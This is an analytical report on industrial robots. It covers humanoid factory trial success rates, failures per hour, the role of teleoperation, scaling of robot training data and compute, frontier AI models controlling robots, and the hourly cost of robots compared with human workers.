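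AgiBot's wheeled G2 has the best published success rate. In a trial at a large Chinese electronics manufacturer, it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), which spells the maker's name PIABOT. On another line, a G2 tapped holes in seat-belt components in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker had typically taken about 18. The robot would be 40% more productive per hour than the worker, but only if it sustained its best time.

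Other trials have had less impressive results. At a Siemens factory in Germany, a robot from the British company Humanoid moved about 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours and completed over 90% of its tasks, according to Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, says its robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, though that figure applies to one type of fabric and one category of product.

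These results suggest that a robot's throughput relative to a human's depends more on the task than on the robot's general ability. Robots come close to human speed when the motion is short, the objects are similar and small errors are tolerable, but they are much slower when they have to carry things, position them carefully or adjust their grip. The parcel figure is therefore a poor guide to factory work as a whole. For humanoids in factories today, 0.3 to 0.5 times human throughput is a more reasonable starting point, with values near 1 for a few well-chosen jobs.

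### Failures per hour

A success rate of 98% sounds high, but a robot on a short cycle makes many attempts. The number of failures per hour is:

- failures per hour = cycles per hour × (1 − success rate)

A robot that takes 40 seconds per cycle makes 90 attempts an hour. At a 98% success rate it fails 1.8 times an hour, while at 99.9% it fails about once every 11 hours, or less than once per normal shift on average. Cutting the failure rate from 2% to 0.1% barely changes output, but it determines whether someone has to stand nearby, which affects the cost of supervision.

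| Robot and task | Attempts per hour | Success rate | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid's robot moving containers at Siemens | 60 | 90% | 6 |
| Leju's Kuavo loading parts at ZhaoFeng | 90 | 98% | 1.8 |
| Figure 02 at BMW, if it had just met its targets | 43 | 99% | 0.4 |
| DYNA Robotics' robot folding napkins | 35 | 99.4% | 0.2 |
| A robot on a 40-second cycle with 99.9% success | 90 | 99.9% | 0.09 |

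Several companies report success as "over" a round number, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table. But if all 15 of ZhaoFeng's robots ran continuously at the listed rate, together they would fail 27 times an hour, or about once every two minutes.

A faster robot needs a higher success rate to work as long without human help. At the speed of Figure's parcel contest, a robot makes about 1,270 attempts an hour, so even 99.9% success would leave more than one error an hour. Some errors disrupt work more than others. A parcel that lands with its barcode facing up can go around again, while a badly placed metal part can stop a welding line.

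Figure's target of no interventions at BMW was much stricter than its 99% accuracy target, unless the robot could correct most of its own mistakes. With an 84-second cycle, a 99% success rate means about four failures in a ten-hour shift. To have fewer than one, the robot would need to succeed in almost 99.8% of cycles.

A robot from DYNA Robotics, an American company, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, according to Rivière and Denain. It had a 99.4% success rate and worked at 60% of human speed. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed quality checks. These results are stronger evidence of productive deployment than most of the humanoid trials, although towels and napkins are unusually uniform.

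Short trials can't establish very high reliability. After *n* consecutive successes, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For the G2's 2,283 error-free tasks, that upper limit is 0.13%, or roughly three failures in an eight-hour shift. Confirming a 99.9% success rate with the same confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive successes, or 33 hours at 40 seconds a cycle. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same and that the company did not select its best day to report.

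According to City News Service, robots can exceed 95% success in a laboratory, but ZhaoFeng's robots had to cope with oil stains, shifting light and people walking past in the factory. They couldn't hold parts steadily until they had gone through about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated adjustments. A success rate measured after that kind of tuning is weak evidence of how robots will perform in their first months at another factory.

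### Where people still operate the robots

When a robot can't finish a task, a person can take over on site or remotely, which is called teleoperation. Teleoperation is most visible in household and service robots. Market Business News reports that buyers of NEO, 1X's home humanoid, will be able to schedule sessions with a remote expert who supervises tasks the robot doesn't know. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but Rivière and Denain report that many unusual situations needed a remote operator.

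Developers also use teleoperation to record training data. The Robot Olympics' designer told Scientific American that this involves guiding the robot through each task hundreds of times. A robot under remote control for this purpose may handle real parts on a real production line, so people can easily mistake it for an autonomous worker.

Remote control seems to play a smaller part in the factory trials. Figure described its parcel sorting as autonomous, and Humanoid's robot at Siemens worked independently. Factories have staff nearby who can pick up a dropped part, so they need a remote operator less than a household does. According to Jacobs, workers also have to change the Walker S2's hands when it switches tasks. This is a significant limitation for a robot whose main selling point is flexibility.

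For forecasting, a count of interventions per hour would be more useful than the word "autonomous", but companies rarely publish one.

### Purpose-built warehouse robots

The most capable warehouse robots are not humanoids. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It can handle books, bottles and soft bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put robots' reliability in such warehouses above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%.

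Both robots achieve this by giving up flexibility. Vulcan works in an area closed to people, barely moves from its place and calls for help with the rare item it can't handle. An employee has to bring Stretch to each container. Neither can switch between many different tasks, so neither counts as a general-purpose robot or toward the deployment thresholds. But they compete with humanoids for the same work. If purpose-built machines take over picking, unloading and sorting first, humanoids will be left with the jobs that are too varied or too small for a dedicated machine.

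In ZhaoFeng's workshop, for example, a fixed arm can complete a cycle in as little as 10 seconds, which is faster than a person and about four times as fast as a Kuavo. City News Service says that smaller manufacturers may still prefer a humanoid because they often switch their lines between products, and an arm can't easily adapt. That argument is sound if the humanoid adapts more quickly, but the 15,000 practice grasps suggest that it still needs a lot of training to adapt.

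Experts disagree about whether carmakers need humanoids to sort parts. Figure says fixed automation can't do the job at BMW because the parts arrive in unpredictable positions and the robot also has to pull a heavy cart. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, argues that there are often simpler and cheaper ways to automate such basic tasks, according to Vanguardia. Vulcan's success counts against the first half of Figure's argument, since a fixed arm can evidently pick varied items from cluttered spaces. Pulling the cart requires a mobile robot, but not necessarily one with legs. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, has said that hands are useful in factories but that it isn't clear legs are.

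Rivière and Denain describe a broader version of this dispute, in which one side holds that manufacturers have already given repetitive work to machines and work that needs judgement to people, so few jobs remain for a more dexterous robot. The other side holds that flexible robots would let smaller firms automate. That depends on whether robots can transfer their skills to new parts, because a robot that needs months of tuning for each one would suit those firms no better than a custom production line.

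### Transfer to new places and tasks

The best recent evidence on whether robots' skills transfer to new settings comes from homes. In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5, a new version of its control software, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had never collected data. Figure's chief executive announced the test and posted four hours of footage (Adcock, 2026). The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. It worked with the furniture already in each home and with toys, towels and bedding that were not in its task training.

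Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring criteria in advance and used one unchanged model for each task in all 30 homes. The robot got no credit for a partly finished task, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. To succeed at tidying, it had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy.

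Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also tested a second model that had the same design and task training but had not first learned from Index, the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. That model succeeded in 8.3% of trials (most reports say 9%). The evaluators did not know which model they were scoring and everything else was equal, so the comparison is good evidence that the human data caused the improvement.

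A 56% success rate is far too low for paid work, but the scoring makes the robot look clumsier than it is. If tidying 14 toys had the same success rate as the test overall, and each toy were an independent step, the robot would have to handle each toy correctly about 96% of the time. The same calculation gives about 84% per toy for the second model. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and the robot could correct some mistakes. Long factory jobs are much harder than single movements for the same reason, since each step adds a chance of failure. If each step in a ten-step job succeeds 98% of the time, the whole job goes right in only 82% of attempts.

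The test measured transfer to new places and objects, but not to new tasks. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure had already trained the robot to tidy, fold and make beds in other locations. Figure says it has not solved general humanoid robotics. Transfer to new places and objects would let a factory owner install a robot at a second plant without collecting data there. With transfer to new tasks, the owner could give the robot a new job with little or no training, which is what would set it apart from a conventional arm.

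The factory trials provide little evidence of either kind. Figure 02 did one job at BMW throughout its deployment. ZhaoFeng's robots handle more than ten types of part, but only within a narrow range of sizes and after extensive practice. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people. Figure's move from loading sheet metal to sorting parts at the same plant could be a useful test if the company reports how much new data and engineering the second job required. Helix 2.5 still has to be taught each new job, though Figure says that in the home test it needed half as much task data as its predecessor to reach a similar success rate.

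## Data, training compute and whether better AI will speed up robotics

Figure's home test showed how much a robot's success depends on what its model learned before the robot attempted the task. Chatbots improved steadily and predictably as they were trained on more data with more compute, and robot developers would like to repeat this. Robots have much less data to learn from, which has also kept their training compute small.

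### How a robot model learns

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots. The most common kind is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model already trained on images and text to recognise objects and follow instructions. This starting model, or backbone, is often small. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion.

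The developers then add an action head, a network that produces the movements, and train it on recordings of tasks. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method called flow matching, which mixes random noise into recorded movements and trains the head to work back towards the originals. On a working robot, the head starts from pure noise and refines it in four steps into a short sequence of commands. A last round of training, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to a particular robot and job.

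A world action model (WAM) instead predicts video of what will happen next and derives the robot's movements from that prediction. This lets it learn a good deal from video without robot commands.

### Why robot data is scarce

Chatbots learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody has a comparable store of data on robot movements, so developers have to make their own.

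Teleoperation provides the most direct training data, because it records both what the robot's cameras saw and the commands that moved it. Collecting it is slow because, as Sartor and Thompson (2024) point out in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, the amount of data grows only in proportion to human working time, and one robot can never supply more than 24 hours a day. The blogger jacobrintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, puts the price of high-quality real-world data at $40 to $60 an hour and thinks a company that relies on it alone cannot survive. At that price, half a million hours would cost $20 million to $30 million, which a well-funded company can afford. A hundred times as much data would cost $2 billion to $3 billion.

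Very little robot training data is public. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) combined 23 public datasets and got 6,692 hours of recorded robot action, about as many hours as one person works in three and a half years. The recordings came from 12 kinds of robot and used 26 command formats. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot recordings are also highly correlated with one another, so a large part of a dataset may add little to what a model learns from the rest.

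Video of people working is much easier to get, especially from head-mounted cameras. But it doesn't record how hard a hand pressed, and human hands differ from robot grippers. Some companies therefore give workers wearable devices or hand-held grippers that record movements as well as images. Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, built its whole pretraining dataset this way.

Developers can generate as much simulated data as their computing power allows. But friction and contact are hard to simulate, so a robot that has learned to handle delicate objects in simulation may fail with real ones. Sartor and Thompson call this the "sim-to-real gap".

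Working robots could eventually supply more data than any of these. If 5,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record 10 million hours, ten times the largest training set reported so far. But most of those hours would repeat the same few jobs, so the data's value would depend on how varied the robots' work was.

### What more data buys

Researchers often describe the benefit of scale with a power law, in which error falls by the same *fraction* each time the data grows tenfold:

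- error = (A / D)^α

Here D is the amount of data, A is a constant and α sets how quickly the error falls. If α is 0.3 and a robot trained on 10,000 hours of data fails 20% of the time, ten times the data would multiply its failure rate by 10^−0.3, or about half. It would fail 10% of the time after 100,000 hours and 5% after a million. To work a shift mostly unattended, it would need a failure rate of 0.1%, which would take nearly 50 million times the original data. Even with a fairly steep power law, broad pretraining can't make a robot reliable enough for a factory without some other kind of training on the specific job.

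Sartor and Thompson made the first broad attempt to measure scaling laws in robotics. They reviewed 327 papers and found that 13% contained some form of scaling study. They fitted a separate curve to each usable study and concluded that robots' performance follows power laws in data, model size and compute, and improves faster with scale than language models do. They also found that new abilities appeared as models grew.

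Sartor and Thompson's result was encouraging but weak. All their compute results came from one paper. They accepted studies with as few as three data points, and a power law with an added constant passes through any three suitable points exactly, so those studies can't show whether the law is right. The comparison with language is also loose, because they measured success at tasks, while the language studies measured errors in predicting text. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* finds the same type of law in models that imitate behaviour or predict an environment, but its coefficients depend heavily on the task and the model's design, so a forecaster can't apply one robot's exponent to another.

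Robot developers have since tested the idea on much more data. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a power law in a dataset of 270,000 hours, 40 times the public total that Zholus and colleagues assembled. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped learning from new data, while those with 6 billion and 7 billion kept improving. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week and said that data no longer limited robotics. By April 2026 it had over half a million hours, about what that rate would produce.

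Generalist AI then fine-tuned its next model, GEN-1, with about an hour of robot data for each task. Average success was 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. These averages match the results for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist says some other tasks did not reach 99%. GEN-1 also had new training methods, including practice by trial and error, so the rise from 64% to 99% doesn't isolate the effect of data. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence that pretraining helps.

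Generalist AI's latest model needs even less data to learn a new task. According to the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten new tasks after seeing a single demonstration of each, with no further training. Five minutes of data per task raised the success rate to 83%. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or a zip, but the factory trials have mostly failed to show this kind of transfer to new tasks. Robots may soon need far less practice than the 15,000 grasps used for one workshop.

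Other groups have found that video of people helps robots in a similar way. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of this video and found that prediction error fell by a nearly constant *amount* each time the hours doubled. Success on real robots also improved. *HumanScale* (2026) found the same pattern from 100 to 5,000 hours, and reported that human video could work better than the same number of hours of robot data. The gains from each doubling must eventually shrink, since error can't fall below zero, but neither study had reached that point.

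Pretraining on human video can make a large difference when a task needs fingers. In *Motus2* (2026), a robot hand failed every attempt at five tasks, including screwing in a bulb, when its model had no such pretraining. With it, the hand succeeded in 51% of attempts, and further training on robot data raised that to 84%. Human video seems to replace much of the robot data, but not all.

Datasets are growing quickly. In January 2026, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used about 20,000 hours of robot data, and by July *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) had more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that another model, Dyna-2, was trained on a million hours of human video. Open-HumanWAM's own experiments suggest that variety matters as well as quantity, so a million hours recorded in similar kitchens may be less useful than a much smaller collection from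 many workplaces.

### How much computing training uses

Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation were typically trained with about 1% as much compute as frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. Its survey ended in July 2025, and it measured the gap between the two groups' training compute trends as of 6 August 2025.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to do it in a year |
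|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 5 |
| Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 46 |
| Nvidia's Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter version adapted for robots | 1.4 × 10^24 | 110 |
| xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model | 5.0 × 10^26 | 40,000 |

The last column assumes, as before, that each chip sustains 40% of its peak speed. Grok 4 used about 360 times as much compute as the adapted Cosmos model and 860 times as much as GR00T-N1.5, which suggests that 1% was too high for mid-2025. Epoch AI's trend line for robots is higher partly because it includes PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 system that used a large language model as one of its parts.

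These totals also include the compute used to train the backbone. Training specifically for robotics used much less, at most about 10^23 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in a year.

Many leading robotics groups belong to companies that train far larger models for other purposes. Epoch AI infers that these groups could have used more compute on robots but didn't know how to use it well, and names scarce data and hardware limits as possible reasons. If so, the companies already have the compute, and the amount used to train robotics models could grow a hundredfold soon after there is enough suitable data, even before there is a large fleet of robots.

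Larger runs have probably taken place since the survey ended, but developers publish few figures. Generalist gives GEN-0's training compute only relative to that of its largest version. By August 2026, GEN-1.5 had been training for over eight months, which suggests a substantial run, though the number of chips is unknown. The RoboJEPA models are more open but not especially large, with at most 8 billion parameters. Only those trained with more than 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of what π0.5 used, could solve simulated tasks that involved moving objects.

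Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of data. If one second of recording makes 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, then one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model through 270,000 hours of recordings takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, would need 100 times as much compute. To match Grok 4's training compute, the model and the data would both have to grow about 110-fold, to 770 billion parameters and 30 million hours. Repeated passes through the same data would reduce the hours needed, but with diminishing returns.

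Training a robot model with 100 times the compute of GR00T-N1.5 would occupy about 4,600 H100s for a year, or 0.03% of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025. Training one at Grok 4's scale would take about 0.25%. Neither run alone would reach the 1% threshold for a material load. Several companies training at Grok 4's scale could reach it, particularly because developers also run many experiments for each model they release.

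Tesla's computing capacity is already much larger than any of these runs would need. Tesla said in its third-quarter statement that it was on track for 400 megawatts of training compute by the end of 2026, for both its cars and its Optimus humanoids, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 400 megawatts would power roughly 290,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the capacity in H100-equivalents is probably higher. Converge Digest reported that earlier in the year Tesla listed over 230,000 H100-equivalents in two clusters at its Texas factory, though one was still in an early stage of expansion.

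If the world's stock of AI chips keeps doubling every nine months, it will reach about 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, and Tesla's cluster would be around 1% of that. Tesla has not said how it divides the cluster between cars and robots. It has millions of cars and only early production of Optimus, so counting the whole cluster as robot compute could make the robot load look material before it is. But even a tenth of the cluster would be about 29,000 H100e, several times what a hundredfold scale-up of GR00T-N1.5 would need, so it would be a mistake to estimate robot compute from published training runs alone.

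Simulation and world models also require computing beyond those runs. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to a robot's actions, and developers use it to generate training data or plan movements. Nvidia used its Cosmos models to produce training data for GR00T-N1. According to Epoch AI, the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 30 times the robot-specific training of GR00T-N1.5. Generating the data took more computing, and Epoch AI's robot totals exclude both that and the training of Cosmos.

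World models could raise demand for compute faster than recorded data does, because a developer can always generate more video. But this growth is not certain. Generalist used no simulation data to pretrain GEN-1.5, and there is no reliable public estimate of what the industry spends on simulation.

### Whether frontier AI can take a shortcut

So far, robotics has gained surprisingly little from each new frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that this could change suddenly if frontier models learn to control robots directly or help researchers build better simulations and training methods. Robots could then improve faster than scaling laws based on today's methods predict.

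Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues the opposite. It says robotics requires more than intelligence, because researchers still have to collect physical data, test their ideas in the real world and build better hands. A very capable AI would shorten that work without removing it.

#### Direct control

In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that if chatbots could control robots directly, new abilities would spread through existing robots far more quickly than if each maker had to train its own model. He compares the chatbot to a puppeteer. It would run in the cloud, and any robot with an internet connection could use it without new hardware.

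General-purpose models controlled robots poorly in tests in mid-2026. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, had several models steer a simulated arm through kitchen tasks. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks. None could get a Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model generated its response. Controlling the legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

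OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been better at choosing what a robot should do than at moving it quickly. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), it succeeded at 48% of a set of gripper tasks when combined with π0.5. It failed all five attempts to guide a walking robot over an obstacle course. One 30-second run took 250 calls to the model averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of waiting. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports benchmark results competitive with those of other systems and finds that Astra could use touch to correct its movements, but concludes that safe, efficient and reliable action remains a challenge.

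The kind of command a model gives the robot also affects its success. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra's success rate fell by almost 6 percentage points when it had to set the angle of each joint instead of saying where the hand should go. This fits a result from Berman and colleagues, who gave models a cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point. With the cursor, the success rate of Anthropic's Mythos Preview rose from 6% to 32% on a subset of the tasks. Much of the weakness seems to lie in the connection between the model and the robot, which engineers can improve without waiting for a smarter model.

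One solution is to leave fast movements to a trained robot model and have the frontier model supervise. In Berman and colleagues' tests, supervision made a VLA worse at tasks it already knew, because the supervisors overrode good decisions. But the strongest supervisors sometimes succeeded at new tasks that the VLA could not do at all. This suggests that factories should use a frontier model to set up new jobs and handle exceptions, but not for routine work.

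Frontier models can also write the robot's program in advance, which avoids the delay. The Decoder reports that an agent tested on *CaP-Bench*, a benchmark for code that controls robots, matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven tasks. It also performed about as well as π0.5 on a test with rearranged objects. The method suits jobs that a programmer could describe in steps, but it is less obviously useful for jobs done by feel, such as fitting a connector into place.

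#### Frontier models inside robot models

Yu and colleagues tried a simpler approach, training only an action head on top of an unchanged frontier-scale model with 552 billion parameters. In one set of simulated tasks, the system succeeded 87.8% of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, while a version with a 2-billion-parameter backbone reached 85.6% after 50. On a real robot, the larger version plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for the smaller one.

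This is some of the best evidence that progress in general AI can carry over to robots. It also counts against ameliakmichael's view, in the leapfrog essay, that better vision-language models no longer help much because current ones already recognise objects well enough. But the advantage was smaller where robot data was plentiful. π0.5, which is far smaller but has trained on a lot of robot data, plugged in the charger 8 times out of 10, one fewer than the giant model. In the simulated tasks, a 32-billion-parameter backbone did as well as the giant one after 50 demonstrations. General knowledge and robot data therefore appear to be partial substitutes for each other.

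#### Research and simulation

Coding agents now do a good share of the work in AI labs, but the leapfrog essay concedes that they have not dramatically accelerated robotics so far, and that this may be a sign that real-world data is hard to replace. Berman and colleagues gave models a graphics chip and four hours to train controllers for legged robots in simulation. Newer models did better than older ones, but none produced a controller that could get the humanoid to stand up.

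Slow physical tests are one possible reason. Researchers have to try changes to a robot on real hardware, whereas they can test changes to a chatbot entirely on a computer. This obstacle is shrinking. Zholus and colleagues found that a world model's prediction error, which they can measure without a robot, closely tracked how well robots performed when they used the model to plan. Researchers could use that error to discard bad ideas early. They can also run reliability tests in parallel, so ten robots could finish the 33-hour test of 99.9% success in an afternoon. Only tests of wear, such as whether a sensor survives a month of hard use, can't be shortened.

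Better simulation has less evidence behind it. Generalist showed GEN-1.5 a demonstration recorded in simulation, and a real robot then did the task. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), experience from simulation halved the time a real robot took to press a lift button. Both results show that a robot can learn what to do from simulation, but they don't show that frontier models can simulate friction or soft materials well enough to replace practice with real objects, which would be necessary to bypass the data problem.

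#### Hardware

Inference Magazine's strongest point is about the limits of robot hands. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while one of the most advanced robot hands can carry 4 kg. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors. The robot hands the magazine compares have 17 and 94 sensors, and better software can't add more.

A reader of the article suggested telling hardware limits from software limits by testing what a person can do with the same robot by remote control. If an experienced operator can do the job, better AI could in principle do it too. By this standard, many light tasks are software problems. GEN-1 performed some tasks faster than its human demonstrators. Durability is a hardware problem, since even a skilled operator can't keep a robot's wrist from wearing out. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that Optimus still needs design changes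 to work for long periods without frequent repairs, according to ETV Bharat. He also said much software work remained before it could do a wide range of jobs.

*The One Nine Thesis* was too optimistic in predicting that robots could reach human speed and 90% general-purpose reliability by the end of 2026. There is no agreed test of general-purpose reliability, but success rates of 56% in Figure's home trials and 59% for GEN-1.5's one-shot learning are well short of 90%. Pessimists underestimated how quickly training data would grow, and few people expected a million hours of usable recordings this soon. Frontier AI will probably keep reducing the robot data each new job needs, but it is unlikely to make such data unnecessary in the next year or two. Progress could speed up suddenly, most likely through AI supervising and programming robots that already have good low-level control.

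The two routes would add to computing demand at different stages. If robots improve mainly through their own data, demand will appear first in training, as developers build larger robot models. If robots rely on frontier models for reasoning, robotics will need little extra training, because other customers have already paid for it. The added demand would come from running the model each time a robot used it. In the gripper tests, Astra used about 23 million tokens per task when it controlled the robot directly, and over 12 million even with π0.5's help.

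## When a robot costs less than a worker or a fixed machine

Better models lead to industrial work only if they make robots cheaper than the alternatives. A factory owner can leave a job to a person or buy a machine built for it, and a general-purpose robot has to beat both. The figure to compare is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

- cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase and installation per working hour + maintenance + energy + supervision) ÷ relative throughput

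The owner spreads the purchase and installation cost over all the hours the robot works before it wears out or becomes obsolete. Dividing the robot's hourly cost by its throughput relative to a human worker's gives the cost of doing one hour of human work. A robot at half human pace takes two hours to do that work, so the cost is twice its hourly cost.

### An illustrative robot

Suppose a robot costs $60,000 installed and works 5,000 hours a year (about 96 a week) for three years. The installed cost comes to $4.00 an hour. Maintenance at 15% of the price each year adds $1.80, and a $30-an-hour minder who looks after six robots adds $5.00. Electricity would add less than ten cents, so the example leaves it out. The total is $10.80 an hour, so work that takes a person an hour costs $27.00 if the robot has 40% of a person's throughput and $13.50 if it has 80%.

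| One change to the example | Cost per robot hour | At 40% throughput | At 80% throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.80 | $27.00 | $13.50 |
| Robot lasts five years | $9.20 | $23.00 | $11.50 |
| Price halves to $30,000 | $7.90 | $19.75 | $9.88 |
| Robot works 2,000 hours a year | $19.50 | $48.75 | $24.38 |
| One minder for two robots | $20.80 | $52.00 | $26.00 |
| One minder for 20 robots | $7.30 | $18.25 | $9.13 |

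Throughput matters most because it divides every other cost. Supervision and working hours come next, and service life matters least. Even a robot that lasted forever would cost $17.00 per human-equivalent hour at 40% throughput, because the owner would still pay for maintenance and supervision.

The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often the robots fail. If each failure takes two minutes to fix, six robots as reliable as Leju's would need about 22 minutes of help an hour. Six robots that failed as often as the one at Siemens would need 72 minutes, more than one person can give.

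The formula can overstate a robot's savings because it assumes that a robot doing half a job saves half a worker. If someone has to stay to do the other half, the robot may save nothing. In Tech.eu's *Kinisi bets on simplicity over spectacle in the robotics race* (2025), Pierce, the founder of the robot maker Kinisi, says customers won't buy a robot that can't do the whole job.

### What robots cost today

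Humanoid prices vary widely because the machines differ. Unitree's R1 starts at $4,900, and a humanoid from the carmaker Chery's robotics subsidiary costs about $41,000, according to Banyan Hill's *Here’s What’s Holding the $38B Robot Boom Back* (2026). At about 25 kg, the R1 is too light to replace a warehouse worker. The investment bank William Blair puts the current price of a humanoid at around $100,000. The consultancy NEXERY gives a range of 2.2 million to 4.9 million Czech koruna, very roughly $100,000 to $230,000, according to Volny.

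Low prices have not been enough to create industrial demand. In China, the daily rent for popular humanoids fell from tens of thousands of yuan in early 2025 to under 1,000 yuan ($150) in many cases, according to Taralej's *Хуманоидните роботи в Китай вече се наемат на рекордно ниски цени*. The rented robots still mostly dance and greet visitors, even though $150 is about what a typical American warehouse labourer earns in eight hours.

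The best evidence on the cost of an industrial humanoid comes from Agility Robotics, which had to disclose its business plan to American regulators before going public. Customers can lease its next robot, Digit 5, for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). They can also buy it for $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, leasing costs $535,000 and buying costs $400,000. At least one customer, an investor in Agility, has paid a similar purchase price, buying five robots for $210,000 each (Sankar, 2026, *Agility Robotics*, an analysis of the filing for the venture firm Dynamo).

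Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. At that rate, a leased robot breaks even at about 68 hours a week (Rojas 2026, *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*). The comparison assumes that Digit does as much in an hour as a person, but Agility has not published how many containers Digit moves per hour. The table shows the result if Digit does only half as much as a person.

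| Hours worked per week | Leased, human throughput | Leased, half throughput | Bought, human throughput | Bought, half throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $51 | $103 | $38 | $77 |
| 80 | $26 | $51 | $19 | $38 |
| 120 | $17 | $34 | $13 | $26 |

At half throughput, a purchased Digit costs less than the worker only if it runs more than about 100 hours a week, and a leased one only if it runs more than about 135. These figures also exclude the time the customer's staff spend helping the robot. Agility's wage figure may be high too. Sankar puts the full cost of an American warehouse labourer at $24 to $28 an hour, based on a median wage of $18.38.

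Until recently, batteries would have kept a robot from working 120 hours a week. Digit 4 ran for two hours for each hour of charging, which limited it to 16 hours a day, or 112 a week. Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, so it could work almost 22 hours a day. For this robot at least, the customer's schedule is now a tighter limit than the battery, since a warehouse that runs one shift has no work for a robot at night.

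There is much less evidence for the five-year life. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in total at customers' sites, which is about how long two robots would work in five years at 120 hours a week. In 2025 Agility wrote down $2.8 million on equipment that consists mainly of deployed robots. Sankar suspects that it was retiring older models early, although the filing doesn't confirm this. Leasing leaves the risk of a shorter life with the manufacturer, which may be one reason it costs a third more than buying.

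Installation may also cost more than Agility's fee suggests. Digital Trends cites an estimate that the robot accounts for about $20 of every $100 spent on deployment, with the rest going to equipment and systems that keep people safe. At that ratio, deploying the illustrative $60,000 robot would cost $300,000, or $20 an hour before maintenance or supervision.

### Why published estimates disagree

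Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35 (Minevich, 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*). The lowest comes from *Humanoid Robots 2026*, a study by the consultancy Roland Berger (2026) that assumes a future price of $20,000 to $30,000 per robot. According to Minevich, the $2 covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the robot itself. Including a $25,000 robot that works 15,000 hours would add only $1.67 an hour. The estimate also leaves out supervision and low throughput, which matter more. Adding the minder from the illustrative example and assuming half of human throughput raises the $2 to about $17.

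JPMorgan estimates that a humanoid costs $10 to $12 an hour, but thinks it currently takes about two to match one worker, which would bring the cost to about $20 to $24. The figures above $35 come from reports on early deployments, where robots work few hours and need a lot of help.

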